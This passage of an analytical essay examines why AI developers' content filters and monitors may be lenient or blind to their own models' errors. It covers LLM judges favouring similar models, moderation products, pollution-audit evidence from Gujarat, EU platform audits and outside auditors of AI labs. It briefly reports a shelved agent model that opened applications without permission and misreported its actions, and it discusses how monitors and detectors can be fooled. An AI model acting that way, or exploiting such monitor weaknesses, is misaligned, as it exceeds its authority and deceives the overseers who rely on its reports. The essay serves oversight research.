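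The decision probably cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because customers already had new models to buy. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and two smaller models a week before the cancellation.

The people most exposed to GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would have been OpenAI's customers. A business doesn't want to pay for an agent that opens applications without permission and then misreports what it did. In the Grok case, the customer received the image and someone else was harmed. A high *s* is easy to explain when the paying customer is the one harmed, so we can't infer from the shelved model how strict OpenAI would be about harm to strangers.

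OpenAI had also restricted itself to some extent. It said that after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, it paused certain frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from being used even inside the company. Once the company has announced a test, a manager who wants to launch anyway has a harder time arguing against it.

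However, OpenAI hasn't given a figure for the standard it applied. If a company lowered its standard so that a model just passed, outsiders would see an ordinary launch. They learn of a strict decision when a product fails to appear or somebody tells a newspaper.

Developers with similar incentives don't always make the same decision. In August, OpenAI paused some work on its models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The difference could reflect their models, their safeguards or their willingness to take risks, and determining which would require access to both companies' tests.

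### When the judge resembles the writer

Even a company that wants a strict filter may build one with the same weaknesses as its model. Developers often use language models to check the output of other language models, since people can't read millions of conversations a day. If the two models were trained on similar data, the one used as a filter may miss the kinds of mistakes the other tends to make.

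Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng studied one version of this problem in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose the better of two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person. In a separate test, it had to identify which one it had written. GPT-4 recognised its own work 73.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

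The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both became more than 90% accurate, and the versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. Training on unrelated tasks didn't explain the pattern. This suggests that recognition contributes to the preference. However, the models are now old, and choosing between two news summaries is very different from deciding whether to stop a dangerous reply.

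A model might also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), using maths, factual and coding questions whose answers they could check. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own work was justified. But when a strong model had answered wrongly, it was especially likely to prefer its wrong answer. This happened less when the model reasoned at length before judging.

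Shashwat Goel and colleagues extended the question to models that merely resemble each other, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. (The published measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, which makes it more precise.)

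Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. In one example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, when 41% were, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, when 51% were. It overestimated both models and ranked the worse one first. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

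Using another company's model as the judge may therefore help less than hoped. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Large, accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

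A second check can lose much of its benefit if it tends to miss the same requests as the first. Suppose the main model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests, and a classifier also misses 10%. If the failures are independent, 1% of harmful requests get past both. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, the share is 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%. A developer that tested the two layers separately and multiplied the results would then underestimate the risk by more than a factor of five.

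We don't know the correlation for real safety classifiers. Developers train them for a narrow task, often on examples of deliberate attacks, so they may not share the habits of a general-purpose judge. In Afane and colleagues' phishing test, OpenAI's model caught emails rewritten by GPT-4o about as well as Anthropic's model did, so the test showed no sign of favouritism.

Shared blind spots seem more worrying when a developer monitors its model's own conduct, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra, than when it screens users' requests. A classifier that screens a request for a weapon is judging text the user wrote. A monitor that checks whether an agent exceeded its authority has to judge the agent's own account of what it did, and a monitor built on a similar model might accept the same excuse the agent did. In some of these cases, the developer can avoid that judgement by using a permission system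 that denies the agent access to a file, whatever its reason for opening it.

### Moderation models as products

Some developers also offer their filters to other businesses. OpenAI provides a free moderation service that scores text and images for categories such as violence and self-harm, and each business can choose its own thresholds. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are models that businesses can download and run themselves. Microsoft and Amazon charge for moderation through their cloud services.

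In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model that applies whatever written policy a business gives it. A school and a gaming forum could use the same model with different rules, without retraining it. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard could be slow and expensive to run.

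Giving away a filter can help a developer sell its generator, because a shop is more willing to put a chatbot on its website if it can screen what the chatbot writes. The developer normally charges for a reply even if the shop's filter blocks it. As with a monthly fee for a writing tool, this revenue gives the developer no direct reason to make the filter lenient. A strict filter would lose the developer money only if customers blamed the chatbot for too many blocked replies and switched to another.

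The supplier still has influence through the categories it defines and the settings it recommends, which busy customers may never change. Going by Goel and colleagues' results, a moderation model might also miss more problems in text from its maker's own chatbot, even if nobody intended it.

No published test seems to have measured whether the main commercial moderation models miss harmful replies more often when the replies come from their own makers' chatbots. Researchers could collect replies to the same borderline questions from several companies' chatbots, have people label them without knowing which chatbot wrote them, and compare how often each moderation model misses harmful replies from each chatbot. The test would be most reliable with downloadable models, because the copy being tested stays the same. A company can change a hosted service at any time, and it can run the classifiers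 on its own chatbot with settings that customers never see.

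## Which outside checks keep a company's filter honest?

Outsiders can't see most of what determines how a filter behaves, including its threshold, its misses and the exceptions the company makes. The best evidence that an outside check can work comes from research on audits of factory pollution in India. The audits now planned for AI companies lack most of the features tested in that research.

### Separating the filter team from revenue targets

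A company can keep its filter in-house but assign it to people without sales targets. At Meta, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers had guidance on how much revenue its actions could cost the company. A separate team would have its own budget, report to the board and set thresholds without asking the ad business. In the cut-off formula, it would weigh harm against wrongful blocks and ignore both kinds of revenue. With the earlier numbers, ignoring revenue lowers the cut-off from 0.50 to 4/14, or about 0.29.

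Credit ratings, which companies usually pay for when they issue bonds, provide some evidence that commercial pressure makes judgments less accurate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of two teams at one rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged bundles of debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference predicted later downgrades. But the teams did different jobs, so commercial pressure may not explain the whole difference.

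A separate team still depends on the company for money and permission. Within months, Meta's China team halved the share of revenue that came from banned ads, and Meta then disbanded the team.

Moving the filter to another company would prevent that, but the filter would lose access to the maker's watermark key, logs and early samples. In the earlier example of 3,000 AI-written items, losing the watermark would reduce the number caught from 2,120 to 1,800. An in-house team can also show the tool's engineers what the filter keeps catching, so they can fix it in the tool.

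A reasonable compromise is to give the filter team the keys and logs but give product managers no say over thresholds. Outsiders then need a way to check that the company sticks to this.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit a yearly audit, and each normally chooses and pays its own auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, so some auditors presumably skipped the measurements.

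Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
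- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

The engineers also took readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard.

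The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the results held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's work under each system. So the improvement came from the incentives, not from hiring more honest firms.

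The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The new system also didn't end false reporting. Gujarat's regulator had real power and had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of these plants in the previous year, so an accurate audit might achieve much less where nobody acts on it.

An ad filter could be audited in a similar way. A regulator would pick the auditor by lot and pay for the work with a levy on platforms. The auditor would label a random sample of ads that the filter let through, and a second team would relabel a fifth of them. An auditor who falsified ten labels would have an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Pollution readings come from an instrument, but two honest people can disagree about whether an ad is misleading, so the second team would have to allow for ordinary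 disagreement and look for errors that consistently favour the platform.

### Who pays for the verdict

Credit ratings suggest that who pays an auditor matters even when the auditor has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues cite another 2011 study, by Strobl and Xia, which compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake.

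Under a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, rating agencies would collect their fees upfront and keep them even if the client disliked the rating. But the client could still take its next bond to a more generous agency, so upfront payment solves less of the problem than random assignment does.

### What the EU's platform audits have found

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how online services handle illegal content and other risks. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Zornetta (2026) calls this one of the law's most significant innovations, because critics have long seen platforms' transparency reports as public relations. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did.

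In 2024, auditors reached at least one negative conclusion about all 19 audited services except Wikipedia, according to the magazine Compact. In 2025, 19 of the 23 services in scope received a negative opinion, and only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive one.

The results look much better when individual conclusions are counted. KPMG (2026), one of the auditors, found that negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Both counts are accurate, but the overall opinions look worse because a single failure makes an opinion negative. If a platform had 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. Google (2025) complains about this rule, noting that its auditor found it had complied with 94% of its obligations.

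Content moderation drew more negative opinions than any other subject in the second round of DSA audits, according to KPMG. Those opinions don't measure how much the filters missed, because a negative conclusion may concern only how a company documents its compliance, as Google points out. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also describes platforms defining their own benchmarks for compliance.

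The audits are weakest on the duty to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as threats to public health or elections. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) covers all 19 first-round reports and finds that auditors mostly checked procedures and paperwork. An auditor can confirm that a platform has a written process for reducing scam ads without checking whether there are fewer of them.

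X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions about how a platform handled these risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold judgement in many cases where the European Commission is already investigating, and BDO followed that advice. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. But the advice leaves the public with no audit opinion on the duties that the Commission suspects a platform of breaking.

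Albert notes that some other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically, so the change wasn't improper in itself. The problem is that X chose the new auditor, which Gujarat's experimental system would not have allowed.

### Outside auditors for AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors to check the safety of their AI models. They agreed to the date at a meeting with the US government's AI task force on 3 December, under an accord they had signed at the White House in September. Each must also set up an internal team to monitor safety. The accord is voluntary, and a company that misses the deadline faces no penalty, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says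 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so the companies will be choosing auditors before the standards are due.

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded" evaluator, with staff who work inside Anthropic and have access comparable to an employee's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Accenture therefore has two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

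METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, is more independent. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff offices, equipment and roughly the same access as its own risk team. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic doesn't pay METR and can't veto its reports, though it can demand some redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked publication under earlier terms, although it removed nothing from that review. But Anthropic chose METR, and no second team rechecks METR's work.

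METR has corrected Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it wrote that a speed-up above 2 was plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's own figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

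The figure was just below a limit, as many of the auditors' readings in Gujarat were. But it was a single figure, and Anthropic thought it was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's own estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions. Anthropic had also given METR the data that made the correction possible, whereas Gujarat's auditors never gave anyone such data.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but it means the public can't fully check METR's reasoning and has to trust its judgement.

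The same August report described how Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons had not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even measuring the classifiers' accuracy perfectly would not have revealed this. An embedded auditor could catch it by comparing the number of conversations with the number of classifier checks each week.

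### A test for favouritism

Outsiders can also test a filter without the company's help. Between April 2024 and July 2025, the campaign group HateAid (2025) reported illegal content to large platforms and examined how they handled the reports. Testers could use the same approach to check whether a filter favours its owner's generation tool.

Suppose they submit 1,000 rule-breaking ads made with the company's own tool and 1,000 matching ads made with a rival's. The filter misses 12% of the first group and 8% of the second. The standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in the gap, is

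√(0.12 × 0.88/1,000 + 0.08 × 0.92/1,000) ≈ 0.0134

The gap of 4 percentage points is therefore about three standard errors. A neutral filter would produce a gap this large, in either direction, in about three of every 1,000 tests.

The test ads should be doubtful cases, because the cut-off formula predicts no favouritism on blatant ones. To avoid defrauding anybody, testers could write mildly exaggerated claims for an invented product and withdraw each ad as soon as it passes review.

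Both ads in each pair should start from the same brief and make the same claim, in the same language, format and length. They should also have the same landing page, budget, target audience and submission time. People who don't know which tool made which ad should then rate how seriously each one breaks the rules, and the testers should drop any pair whose ratings differ. Otherwise the filter might pass more of the ads made with the company's tool only because they are milder.

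Matching also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the filter misses both ads in 50 pairs, only the company's own ad in 70 and only the rival's in 30. For the 100 pairs in which the filter misses just one ad, a neutral filter would produce a roughly even split, with a standard error of 5 pairs, so a split of 70 to 30 is four standard errors from neutral.

Each account should submit both the company's ads and the rival's. If ten accounts submit only the company's ads and ten others only the rival's, the results can be misleading, because a filter that flags one account may block all 100 of its ads. Even a correlation of 0.05 between ads from the same account would make the standard error about 2.4 times as large, and the 4-point gap would no longer be convincing.

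A clear gap still wouldn't prove that the company meant to favour its customers. Its filter and its generator might miss the same problems, or the tool might have learned which wording passes review. Testers could submit half of the tool's ads directly from the tool and paste the other half in by hand. If the direct ones passed more often, the company would appear to be using its record of where they came from. This test works best when the tool adds no watermark, since a watermark could survive the pasting and still identify the ads.

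A company might recognise an outside test of its filter from a burst of new accounts, shared payment cards, near-identical ads or campaigns that stop as soon as they pass. It could then be strict with those accounts and lenient with everyone else. Testers can make the test harder to recognise by spreading the ads over several months and recruiting established advertisers. A regulator could also demand the company's logs afterwards and compare how the company treated the test ads and ordinary ones.

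If the test found no gap, the true difference could still be as large as about 2.6 percentage points. The test would need about 3,500 ads of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Finding no gap also wouldn't show that the filter works well, because it might miss half the violations of both kinds. Two effects could also cancel out: a company that recognises its own tool's ads more easily should miss fewer of them, so equal miss rates might mean that it detects more of its customers' violations and then lets some through.

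### Access to detectors and data

Researchers could learn more if they could query a company's detector directly, but evaders could query it too. If each rewrite of a text has a 30% chance of passing, an evader with unlimited checks has an 83% chance of getting a passing version within five attempts. Limiting access to approved users, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their text watermarks, makes evasion harder but excludes most of the people who might find errors. A company could instead let anybody submit a few texts a day.

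The main risk in relying on a company's data is that the company chooses what outsiders see, as Meta did when it cleaned up its Ad Library for regulators' searches. It would be much harder for a company to prepare for a random sample that the regulator drew from the complete logs.

Appeals are another source of data, because the DSA lets users take disputes to independent bodies. One of these, the Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, complained in October 2025 that platforms, especially YouTube, weren't cooperating enough, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). Appeals also can't be used to calculate an overall error rate, since they cover only the decisions somebody noticed and disputed.

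### A duty to publish miss rates

Large platforms in the EU must now publish their moderation figures in a common, machine-readable format. The first reports were due at the end of February 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026). A common format makes platforms easier to compare, but more removals can still mean either a better filter or more abuse.

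A published miss rate would be more useful, and a platform can estimate one by sampling what its filter let through. In the first section's example, a sample of 1,000 items would give an estimate of about 10%, with a likely range of roughly 6% to 14%. A larger platform with the same rates could sample 10,000 items and narrow that range to between 9% and 11%.

To measure how often a filter misses very rare harms, an auditor would have to plant dangerous requests and count how many get through, because a random sample is unlikely to include any. If 100 of 10 million biology requests are malicious, for example, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain none. If the auditor plants 300 dangerous requests and the classifier stops them all, it probably misses fewer than 1% of similar requests. But real attackers may try something different, and a developer that learns what the planted requests look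 like can train its classifier to catch exactly those.

The law would also have to specify who labels the sample. Meta's measured prevalence of nudity rose after it changed how it trained its reviewers, and a company could likewise lower its measured miss rate by narrowing its definition of a violation. Companies should have to publish their false positive rates as well, because if they reported only misses, they could improve the figure by blocking more honest people.

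Publishing figures doesn't force anyone to act on them. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, an analysis with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, compared two rounds of platforms' published risk reports. It found no meaningful change in how the platforms described and dealt with threats to elections and civic debate, even though campaigners had criticised the first round.

### Liability

Liability raises *s*, the share of the harm that the company bears. Outsiders don't need to understand the filter, because the company has its own reason to find the best threshold. But *s* depends on the chance of having to pay as well as on the amount. If only one scam victim in ten can trace the loss to an ad and win in court, a company that must pay full damages still bears only a tenth of the harm. With the earlier numbers and no generation tool, the threshold would then be 5/6, or about 0.83. To make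 the company bear all the harm, courts would have to award ten times the damage in each successful case.

Regulators can avoid much of this problem by fining companies for violations that are easy to verify. Taiwan got Meta to verify advertisers there by threatening to fine it for each unverified scam ad, and nobody had to prove what a victim had lost. But such a rule covers only what the regulator thought to specify.

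Liability can also make a filter too strict. Fraud victims may sue, but a florist whose honest ad was blocked will rarely find a lawsuit worthwhile. A company that pays damages for the fraud it misses, but not for the honest ads it blocks, will block too much unless honest customers can easily appeal or leave.

Liability may also discourage companies from measuring the harm at all. The FTC's reversal in the Rytr case depended partly on what the company knew about its customers, and the lawsuits against Meta quote staff estimates of how much the company earned from scams. Lawyers at another company might conclude that it is safer never to produce such estimates. Legislators could require the measurements and reduce the penalties for companies that publish bad results and act on them.
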